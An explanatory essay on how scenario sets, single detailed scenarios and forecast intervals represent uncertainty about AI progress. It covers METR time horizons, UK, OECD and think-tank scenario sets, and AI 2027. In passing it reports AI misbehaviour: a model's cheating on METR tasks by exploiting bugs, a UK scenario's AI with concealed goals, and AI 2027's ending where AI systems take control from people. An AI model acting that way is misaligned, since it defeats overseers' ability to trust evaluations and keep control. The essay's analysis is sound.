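# How scenario ranges and forecast intervals represent uncertainty about AI progress

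## What scenarios, ranges and forecast intervals are

People who write about the future of artificial intelligence (AI) express uncertainty in three main ways. Some write one detailed story, some publish several contrasting scenarios, and others give a probability distribution, usually summarized as an interval that should contain the outcome with a stated probability, such as 80%.

Scenarios, ranges and forecast intervals can all answer the same question. For example, what will the time horizon of the best AI system be at the end of 2027? METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems, defines a system's time horizon as the length of the tasks it completes half of the time, measured in the hours a skilled person would need. The answers below are invented for illustration.

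- A novelist of the near future writes a story. Coding agents take over the routine work in AI laboratories, new models arrive faster, and by December 2027 the best system has a time horizon of 500 hours, about three months of human work.
- A planning team writes three scenarios. Progress stalls and the horizon ends at 60 hours; progress keeps its present pace and the horizon reaches 500 hours; or AI systems speed up their own development and it reaches 2,000 hours, a working year.
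- A forecaster gives an 80% interval of 100 to 2,500 hours, with 500 hours in the middle.

The novelist, the planning team and the forecaster all give the number 500, but they make different claims. The novelist describes a chain of events and a value at its end, but does not say how probable either is. The planning team claims that each of three futures could happen, but not that the outcome will lie between 60 and 2,000 hours. A horizon of 4,000 hours would therefore embarrass the team without contradicting anything it wrote. Only the forecaster states the probability that the outcome will fall outside the given interval, which is 20%. But the forecaster, unlike the other two, does not explain how the world would arrive at any of these values.

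### The basic terms

A point forecast is a single value, such as 500 hours. A distribution gives a probability for every possible value. The two are easy to confuse when an author offers a "best guess". Suppose the forecaster above holds a lognormal distribution, which is bell-shaped on a scale where equal steps multiply the horizon by equal factors. The forecaster could honestly give the middle value (500 hours), the average (about 1,100 hours) or the peak of the curve when drawn in plain hours (near 100 hours) as a best guess.

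A quantile is a value that marks off a given share of a distribution. An outcome has a 10% probability of falling at or below the 10% quantile, and the 50% quantile is the median. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), a RAND report that language models largely drafted, cites a large survey of AI experts in which the median date for machines outperforming humans at every task was 2047. The median for the full automation of labour was 2116, which shows how much a quantile depends on the exact wording of the quantity.

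A forecaster can also state only part of a distribution. Luke Muehlhauser, then director of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, wrote in 2013 that it was unreasonable to be 70% confident that AI was fewer than 30 years away, and equally unreasonable to be 70% confident that it was more than 100 years away. *Claim* (VipulNaik, 2014) quotes the passage in a comparison of scenarios with numerical forecasts. Muehlhauser's statement puts his 70% quantile more than 30 years ahead and his 30% quantile less than 100 years ahead, which rules out many distributions without predicting a specific date.

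A forecast interval is a span that the forecaster judges to contain the outcome with a stated probability. By convention, an 80% interval usually runs from the 10% quantile to the 90% quantile, here from 100 to 2,500 hours. The span from zero to about 1,440 hours also holds 80% of the probability under the same distribution, so a careful forecaster says which interval they mean.

A scenario is a coherent account of one way the future could go, with or without a probability. Convergence Analysis, an AI governance research group, treats a scenario as a combination of parameter values, often with a narrative. VipulNaik describes scenarios as combining predetermined elements, which all the scenarios share, with critical uncertainties, which differ between them. A scenario can stand alone, as AI 2027 does, or belong to a scenario set, which is a group of contrasting scenarios presented together.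 The UK government and the OECD have both produced scenario sets.

The scenario range is the span from the lowest to the highest value of a quantity in a scenario set. In the invented example, it runs from 60 to 2,000 hours. Some sets have no complete range. The economist Anton Korinek wrote three scenarios for artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly AI that matches people across most kinds of work: AGI in about 5 years, AGI in about 20 years, and "business as usual". The last gives no date for AGI, so the range of arrival dates has no upper end.

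A small set of scenarios is also a selection from a very large number of possible ones. Convergence Analysis describes a study by Kilian and colleagues that listed 14 parameters with 47 values in total, which can be combined in 15,116,544 ways. Kilian and colleagues surveyed experts on each parameter and used a computational method to find four scenarios that captured clusters in the answers. The four scenarios represent what those experts thought plausible, so their value as a guide to the future depends on the experts' judgment.

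A scenario range doesn't come with a probability, so the probability it contains depends on which forecaster's distribution is used. Under the forecaster's distribution, the range of 60 to 2,000 hours contains about 82% of the probability, which happens to be close to that of an 80% interval. Another forecaster might share the median of 500 hours but be much less sure, with an 80% interval of 25 to 10,000 hours. If that distribution is lognormal too, the same scenario range contains only about 54% of the probability.

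Coverage is the share of outcomes that fall inside a forecaster's intervals. If a forecaster gives 80% intervals for 50 quantities and 31 outcomes fall inside, the coverage is 62%. Calibration is agreement between stated probabilities and how often things happen. A calibrated forecaster would expect about 40 of the 50 outcomes to fall inside. If the outcomes are independent, the standard deviation is about three, so 31 is too few to attribute to chance. But outcomes in AI are rarely independent, because one surprise about the pace of progress can push many of them outside their intervals together. A single miss is weak evidence of poor calibration, since a calibrated forecaster misses an average of one 80% interval in five.

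Sharpness is how narrow an interval or distribution is. An interval of 300 to 800 hours is sharper than one of 100 to 2,500. Coverage is easy to achieve with uninformative intervals. For example, a forecaster who gives an absurdly wide interval on eight questions out of ten and an absurdly narrow one on the other two will score 80% coverage.

### METR's time horizon

*Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (METR, 2025) introduced the time horizon, which is the length of task that an AI system completes at a given success rate, usually 50%. Length here means the time a skilled human takes. The tasks come mostly from software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and a computer can score them. According to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, METR pays skilled professionals to do the tasks, times them, and takes the geometric mean of the successful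 times. Where it has no reliable human times, it uses expert estimates or times from its own quality tests. The AI system then attempts each task several times.

METR next fits a curve to the results. In a March note on its modelling assumptions, METR (2026) gives the probability of success on a task of length t as

p = 1 / (1 + e^(−β(ln h − ln t)))

where h and β are numbers that METR fits separately for each system. When t equals h, the probability is one half, so h is the 50% time horizon. The number β sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. The 80% time horizon is h × (1/4)^(1/β): a system with an h of 12 hours and a β of 1 has an 80% horizon of 3 hours.

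A time horizon measures the difficulty of tasks, not how long a system works by itself; AI systems are usually several times faster than people on the tasks they complete. A system's chance of success also varies among tasks whose length matches its 50% horizon. METR found that GPT-5, whose horizon was then about 2 hours 17 minutes, always succeeded on roughly a third of tasks of 90 minutes to 3 hours, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed 228 tasks and 26 AI systems and found that tasks of 2 to 30 minutes hardly differ in difficulty for AI. Raising the horizon from 3 to 30 minutes is therefore much easier than raising it from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold increases.

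On 8 May 2026 METR warned on its chart that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with its current task suite. It did not explain why, but its other publications make the reasons fairly clear. The suite at the time, Time Horizon 1.1, had 228 tasks. When METR (2026) released it in January, only 31 tasks were eight hours or longer, and METR had measured human times for just five of those. No task was longer than 30 hours. To find the length at which a system fails half the time, METR needs enough tasks that the system fails. If the system passes most of the longest tasks, the estimate depends on the assumed shape of the curve relating success to task length.

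METR estimated the horizon of Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 at 12 hours, but the estimate depended heavily on the data. When METR changed the data so that the model passed every task under 15 minutes, the estimate fell to 9 hours, even though the model's record was strictly better, because the fitted curve could now drop more steeply. When METR left out publicly available tasks, the estimate fell to 7 hours 11 minutes. Errors in task lengths probably also inflate the highest horizons, because the tasks listed as longest tend to have overestimated lengths. One rough correction that METR tried would lower the leading models' horizons by about 30%, though METR could not rule out anything from no reduction to 60%. When METR (2026) tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June, the result also depended heavily on how METR detected and treated cheating, meaning the model's attempts to exploit bugs or break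 a task's rules.

The 16-hour limit applies to that suite. METR published an update in November, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). It adds far longer and more open-ended tasks, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which relays MIT Technology Review. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026), citing The Information, reports a new horizon of about one working week, doubling every 3.6 months. If that pace held for another 13 months, the horizon would reach roughly 500 hours at the end of 2027, the middle value in the opening example.

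A one-week time horizon on METR's tasks does not mean a one-week horizon on all work. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) estimates that in October the company's agents succeeded on 46% of its own research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, and on 35% of those that would take four to eight. The tasks and scoring differ from METR's, so these figures do not refute the longer horizon, but they show that a forecast of "the time horizon" is incomplete unless it specifies the tasks it covers.

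The forecast should also name the version of the task suite. When METR changed its suite in January, GPT-5's horizon rose from 138 to 214 minutes and that of one version of GPT-4 fell from 8.5 to 3.6 minutes, though neither model had changed. Even with the suite fixed, the eventual outcome will be an estimate with its own interval. In January one of the measure's authors, writing for METR (2026), gave Claude Opus 4.5 a horizon of about 4 hours 49 minutes but had no idea whether the true value was 3.5 or 6.5 hours. The added long tasks lowered the upper end of that model's 95% interval from 4.4 to 2.3 times the central estimate, but the interval still left out errors in the estimates of how long the tasks take people. In *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend*, ErnestScribbler (2026) calculated that including this uncertainty widens the intervals by 14%, and that a systematic error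 as large as the usual spread between people would move horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. The doubling time barely changed. So if METR measures 2,800 hours at the end of 2027, nobody will be able to say with much confidence that the forecaster's upper limit of 2,500 hours was too low.

### Where the uncertainty comes from

Such intervals describe a measurement of a system that already exists. A forecast adds uncertainty about what happens next, which can have different causes. Parameter uncertainty is not knowing the right numbers to put into a given model. For example, a forecaster may trust that growth is exponential but not know the doubling time. Structural uncertainty is not knowing which model, curve or causal account is right, for instance whether growth will stay exponential. A conditional forecast applies only if a stated assumption holds, such as no deliberate slowdown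 by governments or AI companies. Unknown unknowns are possibilities the forecaster has not thought of and so has not modelled.

### The origins of scenario planning

Early scenario writers wanted to help people think through possible futures, not to predict which one would occur. In the 1950s Herman Kahn, a strategist at the RAND Corporation, wrote accounts of how a nuclear war might begin and unfold, so that officials would consider situations they preferred not to think about. In the early 1970s Pierre Wack and his colleagues at the oil company Royal Dutch Shell adapted the method to prepare managers for more than one future, including a sharp rise in the price of oil. The oil crisis of 1973 made the exercise famous, but the planners had not offered the scenarios as predictions. Convergence Analysis similarly defines scenario planning as a way to evaluate strategies across several plausible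 futures, and recommends it as a complement to forecasting. Sarma and colleagues point out that defence planners prepare for plausible and serious contingencies without waiting for agreement on their probability.

Scenarios can satisfy a planner even if they all turn out wrong, as long as they lead to a better plan. Someone who wants to know where AI will stand at the end of 2027 also needs to know whether a range built from several scenarios contains the outcome more often than a single scenario does, and what a range must include to count as a full forecast. A full forecast states a probability that covers every source of uncertainty, including the chance that its conditions don't hold or that its model is wrong.

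## Scenario sets that carry no probabilities

The UK government, the OECD, the Centre for Future Generations and the Anthropic Institute have all published sets of AI scenarios and deliberately left out probabilities. Some think nobody can honestly assign them, and others think they would not help the people who have to plan.

### The argument from deep uncertainty

The UK Government Office for Science's *AI Scenarios 2030* (2026) states the first view most clearly. Officials wrote it so that government departments could test their policies. It treats the future of AI as a case of deep uncertainty, in which nobody knows the outcome or the full range of possible outcomes. An insurer, by contrast, deals with risk. It cannot tell which houses will burn down next year, but it can estimate how many will from past records, and more records improve the estimate. The officials argue that more data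 and calculation do not resolve deep uncertainty in the same way. The economist Frank Knight drew a similar line between risk and uncertainty in 1921.

If a list of possible futures is incomplete, probabilities spread over that list will mislead. Suppose an official gives 30% to slow progress, 50% to steady progress and 20% to acceleration. The numbers add up to 100%, which leaves nothing for a future that the official hasn't imagined. (Forecasters reply that they can reserve some probability for "something else".)

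The officials are also concerned that a department that thinks one future is the most probable may plan for that one alone. They would rather it tested each policy against every scenario to see where the policy fails. In the Slow Burn scenario, AI displaces mostly junior staff in a few sectors, while in Transformation Economy it displaces a large proportion of cognitive workers by 2030. A retraining scheme sized for Slow Burn would be far too small for Transformation Economy. A department can find this out, and work out what a larger scheme would require, without knowing which scenario is more likely.

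Sarma and colleagues, at RAND, advise American policymakers to use forecasts to structure scenarios rather than optimize around a single estimate. They have in mind plans like those governments keep for a crisis over Taiwan or an attack like that of 11 September 2001. They recommend looking for scenarios that are plausible, consequential and difficult, especially where preparation is poor. Plans for hard cases often turn out to be useful in easier ones, while planners who concentrate on comfortable, seemingly probable futures can be caught unprepared. A probability is also of little help to an official deciding what to do, because knowing that an event has a 20% chance is not enough to work out whether a given policy would raise or lower that chance.

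RAND's advice is compatible with forecasting. Sarma and colleagues think trends in computing power help with prediction, and they want more forecasts of how the future would change under different policies. They also recommend deciding in advance which developments should make planners revise their assumptions, such as AI systems completing software projects of several weeks by themselves. Language models drafted most of RAND's text and researchers revised it, so the wording is a poor guide to what RAND's staff would have written unaided. The analogy with defence planning has a weak point, because a government has a limited budget for contingencies, and how much it spends on a Taiwan crisis depends partly on how likely it thinks one is.

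### How the UK government built its scenarios

The Government Office for Science made its first set in 2023 and published it in April 2025. More than 70 experts contributed. The method combines workshops with general morphological analysis, a technique for working out which states of several variables could plausibly occur together. It has four stages:

1. The officials identified the factors that were both very important to the future of AI and very uncertain. They chose five "critical uncertainties": capability, access, safety, adoption and geopolitics.
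2. For each one they drew an axis between two outcomes for 2030 that were extreme but still plausible.
3. Choosing one end of each axis gives 2⁵ = 32 combinations. The team tested each outcome against every other and removed combinations that were incoherent or implausible, which left 13. Experts then voted for the five that they considered most diverse and informative.
4. The team wrote a full narrative for each of the five.

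For the June 2026 update, the office worked with the AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI systems, and the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology. They kept the method but rewrote the evidence and the scenarios. Job losses became a sixth uncertainty, separate from adoption, because firms can use AI widely without replacing many workers. Each of the six uncertainties has a scale from 1 to 5. The officials also added Augmented Growth, a scenario with entirely new themes, to balance risks with opportunities.

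The five scenarios follow three trajectories for AI capability: progress slows, continues or takes off.

| Scenario | AI capability by 2030 | Other features |
|---|---|---|
| Slow Burn | Outperforms people at a minority of cognitive tasks | Limited adoption, few job losses, security measures mostly work |
| Open Frontier | As in Slow Burn | Openly available models nearly match the best closed ones, and misuse spreads |
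| Augmented Growth | Matches most people at most cognitive tasks | Economic boom, many new jobs, shared safety standards among allies |
| Transformation Economy | As in Augmented Growth | Heavy job losses among cognitive workers, with profits going largely overseas |
| Take-Off | Outperforms experts at virtually all cognitive tasks | An arms race, and AI systems with concealed goals |

The officials treated the likelihood of each scenario as outside the scope of their work. They also assumed that the UK government would not respond with policy, so that departments could try out their own responses.

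Adding probabilities afterwards would be difficult because the scenarios are not mutually exclusive. The officials expect the real future to combine elements of each, or to move from one to another. Probabilities add up to 100% only across outcomes that exclude each other, so a reader would first have to turn the five stories into categories that don't overlap. The three trajectories could serve as those categories if someone defined the boundary between "slowed" and "continued".

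Readers also can't infer probabilities by counting scenarios. Two scenarios have slower progress, two have continued progress and one has a take-off, but this doesn't mean the officials think the chances are 40%, 40% and 20%. Their summary could encourage this mistake, because it lists as a key finding that commercial and security pressures drive rapid, extensive adoption "in most futures". If that means most of the five scenarios, it is weak evidence about the world, because the officials chose the scenarios for how much they differ. Adding another scenario with slow adoption would lower the proportion without changing the likelihood of rapid adoption.

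### The OECD's four classes

In an OECD working paper of February 2026, Hobbs, Docherty and colleagues (2026), in *Exploring possible AI trajectories through 2030*, sort the possible futures by the pace of progress. They used information available up to October 2025 and describe four classes of scenario:

- **Progress stalls.** The best systems of 2030 closely resemble those of 2025, though companies keep finding new uses for them.
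- **Progress slows.** AI systems become useful assistants that complete well-defined tasks of hours or days, while people supply the context and review important decisions.
- **Progress continues.** AI systems perform many professional tasks on a computer that would take a person a month.
- **Progress accelerates.** AI systems match or surpass people at cognitive tasks and pursue broad goals by themselves, though robots still mostly lag behind.

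Each class has two variants in which some abilities develop differently from the rest, including one in which AI becomes superintelligent, meaning better than the most capable people at most or all tasks.

To make the classes comparable, Hobbs and colleagues score nine abilities, from language to robotics, on a scale where 5 is roughly human level. The best systems of late 2024 scored 2 or 3 on all nine, and in the stalling scenario the best systems of 2030 still score 2 or 3. Hobbs and colleagues also extrapolate the 50% time horizon. For a stall, they assume it doubles once more and then stops growing, which gives four hours for software engineering in mid-2030. For a slowdown, they assume each doubling takes 30% longer, which gives two days. METR's December 2025 estimate for Claude Opus 4.5, nearly five hours, was already above the four hours projected for a stall when the paper appeared.

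The team interviewed nine specialists in computer science and robotics, including Yoshua Bengio, Stuart Russell and Hiroshi Ishiguro. It asked them how well they expected AI to perform at its best by 2030, what AI would still be unable to do, what evidence supported or contradicted their view, and when, if ever, AI with little human help would surpass people at most relevant abilities. The team did not ask for a probability in any of the eight questions the paper lists. A larger OECD expert group then reviewed the scenarios.

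The performance levels the nine expected matched the "progress slows" and "progress continues" classes. Some also found acceleration plausible, some found a halt plausible, and others doubted that AI would reach human ability even within decades. All nine considered a wide range of scenarios plausible. Hobbs and colleagues conclude that the evidence is insufficient to discount any of the four classes.

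A future therefore counts as "plausible" unless the evidence rules it out. The paper gives reasons for and against each class. For example, it notes that a stall is less plausible because past rates of innovation make at least some further improvements in algorithms likely by 2030. But a scenario with a 3% chance and one with a 50% chance would both count as plausible. Expectations in the interviews clustered in the middle two classes, which gives some information about relative likelihood, but a policymaker who sees only the four headings will miss it.

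Hobbs and colleagues do not claim that their classes cover every possibility. AI could advance quickly until 2027 and then plateau, which would combine two of the classes and might end at a level that neither describes.

The International AI Safety Report 2026, an expert assessment that Bengio chairs, uses the OECD's classes to discuss how AI might develop by 2030. This spread the classes to a wider audience. But members of the report's writing team contributed to the OECD paper, and Bengio was one of the nine interviewees, so the report's use of the classes isn't an independent judgment that all four are plausible.

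### A think tank's futures and an economic model

Between August 2024 and April 2025, staff at the Centre for Future Generations (CFG), a think tank in Brussels, applied morphological analysis to more variables than the UK government had. They began with 25 factors that could change major decisions about AI and kept nine, preferring those that did not simply cause or follow from one another. The nine include whether AI could make AI research at least three times faster and whether the United States and China start rival national projects. Each has a yes-or-no answer, which gives 2⁹ = 512 combinations.

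The staff discarded combinations that they found inconsistent, implausible or irrelevant, and grouped the rest into about ten stories. After comments from 20 experts, they settled on five scenarios: Plateau, Big AI, Diplomacy, Arms Race and Take-off. Several have more than one ending. The staff had assumed that an AI arms race would lead to acute conflict, but some of the experts thought a long standoff was also possible, so Arms Race can end either way. CFG considered giving likelihoods but decided against it because it wanted readers to examine each future and the decisions leading to it without first asking which was most probable.

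In September 2026, the Anthropic Institute, a research body at the AI company Anthropic, published *Economic Scenarios for Transformative AI* (Korinek, Jones and colleagues, 2026). The paper starts with a mathematical model of the US economy that calculates output, wages and unemployment up to 2030. The model's main inputs are the share of tasks that AI affects, how widely people use it, how much it improves productivity on each task, and how often it replaces workers instead of assisting them.

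Korinek and colleagues run the model with three sets of inputs to compare the consequences of different assumptions, so they attach no probabilities to them. Compared with an economy without AI, GDP in 2030 is 1.6% higher under modest change, 8.3% higher under substantial change and 32% higher under extreme change. In the extreme case, nearly one in five cognitive workers is unemployed. Anthropic's *Scenarios for our Economic Future* is an online version in which readers enter their own expectations and see the resulting economy.

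This lets a reader who disagrees with an assumption alter it and see how much the result changes. In a narrative scenario, by contrast, it is often unclear whether the ending depends on a particular detail.

The three settings broadly match the spread of published predictions, from a low estimate by the economist Daron Acemoglu to studies in which artificial general intelligence greatly accelerates growth. The range shows how much published authors disagree, and the actual outcome could fall outside it if they share a mistake. Korinek and colleagues also surveyed 10,980 US adults, whose median answers implied an economy close to the substantial scenario. The survey shows what the public expects but provides little independent evidence about what AI will do.

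Growth could be faster than in even the extreme scenario. The model leaves out rapid progress in robotics and some of the feedback between AI research and automation, so it cannot produce explosive growth. Korinek and colleagues say its estimates of AI's effect on innovation are probably a lower bound. The model also omits catastrophes and financial crises, which could make the economy of 2030 smaller than in any of the three scenarios.

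### Who removes the other futures

Each morphological analysis began with many more combinations than anyone could publish, so the final set depends on who discarded the others and why. A team can remove a self-contradictory combination by logic alone, but removing one as implausible means judging it too unlikely to matter, which is a rough judgment of probability. The UK team and its experts made such judgments when they cut 32 combinations to 13, although the office does not consider calculating probabilities a remedy for deep uncertainty.

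Defenders of the method can rightly say that it is much easier to recognize a far-fetched future than to choose between 30% and 40% for a realistic one. But this implies that people know something about likelihood, so uncertainty about AI is not total. The method also depends on the team correctly recognizing which futures are far-fetched. CFG's staff dismissed an AI arms race without automated AI research as unrealistic because they thought governments would not treat AI as a top security priority until AI research was automated. Someone who thinks that military uses or national prestige could start such a race would have kept the scenario.

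CFG also left out any future in which powerful AI models are openly available and no large-scale misuse follows, "not because it is unlikely" but because misuse matters more to policymakers. This makes sense for a planning exercise that has room for only a few scenarios. But with nine yes-or-no factors, ruling out one pair of answers to two of them removes a quarter of the 512 combinations. Readers who assume the published scenarios cover everything that could happen will get too negative a view of open models.

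Choosing scenarios for diversity also leaves gaps, because five scenarios can cover both ends of every axis but include few of the possible combinations. Take-Off is the only UK scenario on the fastest trajectory, and it combines very capable AI with poor security and weak international cooperation. The set has no scenario in which equally capable AI stays under control. If a policy fails in Take-Off, the scenario alone won't show whether the cause is the AI's abilities, its hidden goals or the arms race. The Government Office for Science acknowledges a similar gap. Its scenarios generally assume that more capable AI leads to more adoption, though legal, cultural or organizational barriers could prevent that.

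### What the ends of the range mean

The UK team set the ends of its scales according to what it considered plausible by 2030, and it warns that they are not absolute minima or maxima. Its lowest capability score still means systems substantially more capable than those of 2026, while the OECD's lowest class is a plateau near the 2025 level. The two official scenario sets, published four months apart, therefore differ on whether the range should include a halt in progress. The UK team had later evidence, which may explain the difference. Neither team made a mistake by the standards of scenario planning, because those standards require scenarios to be plausible, coherent and different, which a range of any width can satisfy.

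The planning team in the opening example, whose scenarios ended with time horizons of 60, 500 and 2,000 hours, could have chosen 30 and 8,000 hours as the outer values instead. Both sets would be diverse and would help a department find policies that fail in some scenarios, and the wider set might be the better test. But the extra width would reflect how hard a test the team wanted to give its readers, not how uncertain the team was about 2027.

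The ends do show what a group of informed people was unwilling to rule out at a particular date. Similar ends from several groups would be more persuasive if the groups were independent, but these groups overlap. Hobbs and Docherty, who worked on the OECD paper, also contributed to CFG's scenarios. CFG took the UK government's use of morphological analysis as support for its own choice of method. The AI Security Institute helped with the UK update, and one of its staff was among the OECD's nine interviewees. A possibility that these experts overlooked could easily be missing from all three sets.

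## One detailed scenario as a best guess

The teams behind the official scenario sets decline to say which future they expect. *AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025), published in April 2025, presents one detailed story as its five authors' best guess, with predictive accuracy as the stated goal. The lead author, Daniel Kokotajlo, used to work at OpenAI. Another author, Eli Lifland, is a competitive forecaster, and the blogger Scott Alexander rewrote the team's draft to make it more engaging.

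The story follows a fictional American company, OpenBrain, which uses AI to speed up AI research. In early 2026, its system Agent-1 helps it improve its algorithms 50% faster than it otherwise would. China steals the next system in February 2027. In March, OpenBrain runs 200,000 copies of Agent-3, which do the work of 50,000 of the best human programmers working at 30 times normal speed. The story has two endings. In the "race" ending, OpenBrain continues development and AI systems take control from people. In the "slowdown" ending, it pauses to make its systems safer and people keep control.

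### How the authors wrote it

Kokotajlo and colleagues wrote the first period, up to mid-2025, then repeatedly asked themselves what would happen next and wrote the following period, until they reached an ending. They say they scrapped the draft and started again many times. They drew on about 25 tabletop exercises, in which players take the parts of governments, companies and AI systems, and on comments from more than 100 people.

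The AI 2027 team did not aim for a particular ending, and the story led them to the race. They added the slowdown afterwards because they also wanted to show a more hopeful outcome from roughly the same premises. Unlike the OECD's scenarios, the two endings share one account of how fast AI improves before they split, so they give no range for that speed.

Some details were little more than placeholders. In jasmi.news' *forecasts vs. fiction (ft. daniel kokotajlo)*, a 2025 interview, Kokotajlo said that an early draft had California's AI safety bill, SB 1047, becoming law. The bill did not become law. The published story has JD Vance winning the 2028 presidential election. Kokotajlo said the team had asked people in Washington, found that nobody knew, and picked the best guess available.

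### The case for a concrete story

The authors first argue that writing out a future in detail shows a writer what they have overlooked. In one of the team's exercises, a player proposed using very capable AI to build a reliable lie detector. Nobody on the team had considered this, and it changed the course of the exercise. The United States and China could test each other's leaders every day to check that neither was breaking a treaty. But the president also used the machine to test the loyalty of officials, and the results led to a coup and a countercoup.

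Writing a detailed scenario can also expose problems in a policy proposal. *Scenario Scrutiny for AI Policy*, from the AI Futures Project, the nonprofit that published AI 2027, gives an example. While drafting a later scenario, the nonprofit's staff wanted the United States and China to agree on a pause in AI development. They realised that much of the technology for checking compliance didn't exist yet, so they added an earlier crash programme to build it. A general call for "an international agreement" would not have exposed that gap.

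Detail also helps people find where they disagree. Kokotajlo describes two people who each write a dated scenario and compare them. The scenarios might match for three years and then diverge because one person expects AI to improve itself explosively and the other expects it to change the economy gradually. The two then know what they disagree about and roughly when events will show who is right. A critic of AI 2027 can likewise accept the story up to a certain month and write a different continuation.

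Finally, dated claims let readers check a forecast later. Kokotajlo had written a similar scenario in 2021, and by the team's own account it got many things wrong but correctly predicted American controls on chip exports and training runs costing $100 million. AI 2027 contains enough figures for readers to grade it the same way. For example, it predicted that in mid-2025 AI agents would score 65% on OSWorld, a test of basic computer tasks.

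These are good reasons to write in detail, but most don't favor writing only one scenario. A planning team with five detailed scenarios would notice five sets of gaps. Only the last argument depends on the authors saying which future they expect, and a grader still learns less from that than from a forecaster's intervals. The grader can count how many details came true, but can't tell from the count whether the authors were overconfident, because they didn't state how many they expected to come true.

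### The most likely year and the median year

Many readers took the title to mean that the authors expected AGI by 2027. On 22 November 2025, the authors added a note to the front page saying that they don't know exactly when AGI will be built, and that when they published, 2027 was their most likely year but their medians were somewhat later.

The mode, or most likely single value, comes before the median when a distribution is skewed towards late dates. Distributions for AGI usually have this skew because AGI cannot arrive before today but could take decades. The invented distribution below illustrates this for someone writing in 2025.

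| Year AGI arrives | Probability | Probability by the end of that year |
|---|---|---|
| 2026 | 8% | 8% |
| 2027 | 18% | 26% |
| 2028 | 15% | 41% |
| 2029 | 11% | 52% |
| 2030 | 8% | 60% |
| Later or never | 40% | 100% |

The mode of this person's forecast is 2027 and the median is 2029. They can honestly call 2027 the most likely year for AGI to arrive while thinking there is a 74% chance that it will not have arrived by the end of that year.

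The authors' later comments show that the choice of year was also partly an accident. Kokotajlo has said that his median was 2027 when the team started writing and moved to 2028 during the writing. Lifland's median was always later, in the early 2030s. A co-author added that the story was meant to represent Kokotajlo's view, and that shifting the dates in a nearly finished draft a year later would have taken a lot of work.

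In an online discussion, a reader called it somewhat disingenuous to pick the most likely year when the authors' medians were later. The same co-author replied that using the modal year is fine if it falls between roughly the 15th and 85th percentiles of the forecast and the authors are open about it. In the table, 2027 spans the 8th to 26th percentiles, so it would narrowly meet this standard.

It is harder to say whether the team was open enough. Kokotajlo points out that the first footnote said the medians were later than the story's timeline, but he agrees that the team should have been clearer. A co-author who considered the story faster than about 80% of possible futures also conceded that the first release should have done more to show how uncertain the dates were. This co-author thought the supporting forecasts needed a stronger warning about how much they relied on guesswork, and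 said the team had not expected so many readers.

In January 2026 the AI Futures Project's *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027* criticized newspapers for comparing the authors' old modes with their new medians, but admitted that the project hadn't reported its old medians or new modes very prominently. A newspaper that made this comparison with the table above would report a delay from 2027 to 2029, even though the forecast had not changed.

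Another reader defended AI 2027 by comparing it to a project plan. If you expect a project to take six months, the steps you write out may add up to only four, because the other two months are an allowance for delays you can't identify in advance. The step-by-step version is still easier for a colleague to criticize. By this reasoning, AI 2027 describes what happens if no particular thing goes wrong, while the medians allow for something going wrong. This seems right to me as a description of how such stories get written, but it implies that a story that gives each step its most likely duration will tend to finish too early, since steps can overrun by far more than they can finish ahead of time.

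### Ten likely steps make an unlikely story

A long scenario is unlikely to happen in full, even if its year is right. If a scenario has ten steps, and each has an 80% chance of happening once all the earlier ones have happened, the chance of the whole scenario is 0.8^10, or about 11%. AI 2027 contains far more than ten claims.

Readers tend to find a story more likely when it has more detail, because detail makes it easier to imagine. In a 1983 paper, Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman called one form of this mistake the conjunction fallacy. In their best-known experiment, they described a woman called Linda, who had been an outspoken student concerned with discrimination and social justice, and asked 142 students whether she was more likely to be a bank teller or a bank teller who was active in the feminist movement. The second answer can't be more likely, since every feminist bank teller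 is a bank teller, but 85% of the students chose it.

Another of their experiments is closer to scenario writing. In 1982 they questioned 115 people at a conference on forecasting, most of them professional analysts. One group estimated the probability that the United States and the Soviet Union would completely suspend diplomatic relations in 1983. The other group estimated the probability of both that suspension and a Soviet invasion of Poland. The first group's average estimate was 0.14% and the second group's was 0.47%, so adding an event made the forecast seem more than three times as likely.

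The experiment shows that the two groups' estimates were inconsistent, but not which of them was wrong. The invasion of Poland may have made the second group overestimate the danger, or the first group may have given too low a number because nobody had suggested a way for relations to break down. The second explanation would support Kokotajlo's view that concrete stories reveal possibilities people have missed. Either way, someone who has just read a vivid scenario should not trust their feeling about how likely it is. The AI Futures Project itself warns that writers may overestimate how likely their scenario is because they can imagine it more easily than those they haven't written. It also notes that a scenario doesn't show which parts its authors are sure of, since it would be awkward to write that something happens "with 38% probability" in the middle of a story.

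Kokotajlo accepted the multiplication argument when his interviewer, Jasmine Sun, put it to him. He said the probability of literally this scenario was extremely small, but that he expected many broad similarities between the story and what would actually happen.

A defender could also say that the steps share causes. Suppose there is a 75% chance that AI research turns out to be easy to automate. If it does, each of ten steps has a 95% chance of happening; if not, each has a 35% chance. Each step considered alone still has an 80% chance, but the chance of all ten is now about 45%, because the same fact makes all of them likely. This is a good answer to a critic who estimates each step separately and multiplies the results. It doesn't help against the original calculation, in which each 80% already assumes the earlier steps have happened. There the defender has to argue that 80% is too low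 for the later steps. That is true in this example, where the second step has an 88% chance once the first has happened, and the tenth has an almost 95% chance once the other nine have.

The better reply is that a scenario can stand for a family of similar futures. In AXRP's *50* (2026), a podcast interview, Lifland said that the authors tried to choose what they thought most likely on the most important points, such as timing, misaligned AI and the government's involvement. They then filled in details they knew were individually unlikely, including the exact goals the AI systems develop. If only three of the ten steps matter, and each has an 80% chance given the ones before it, the family of futures that share those three steps has a probability of about 51%.

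But the authors would have to say in advance which futures belong to the family, and a looser definition makes the family more likely but less informative. "Many broad similarities" could describe a future in which AI takes over programming in 2027 and nothing dramatic follows, or one in which the whole story happens in 2035. A sceptic and a supporter could then disagree about whether the same events proved AI 2027 right.

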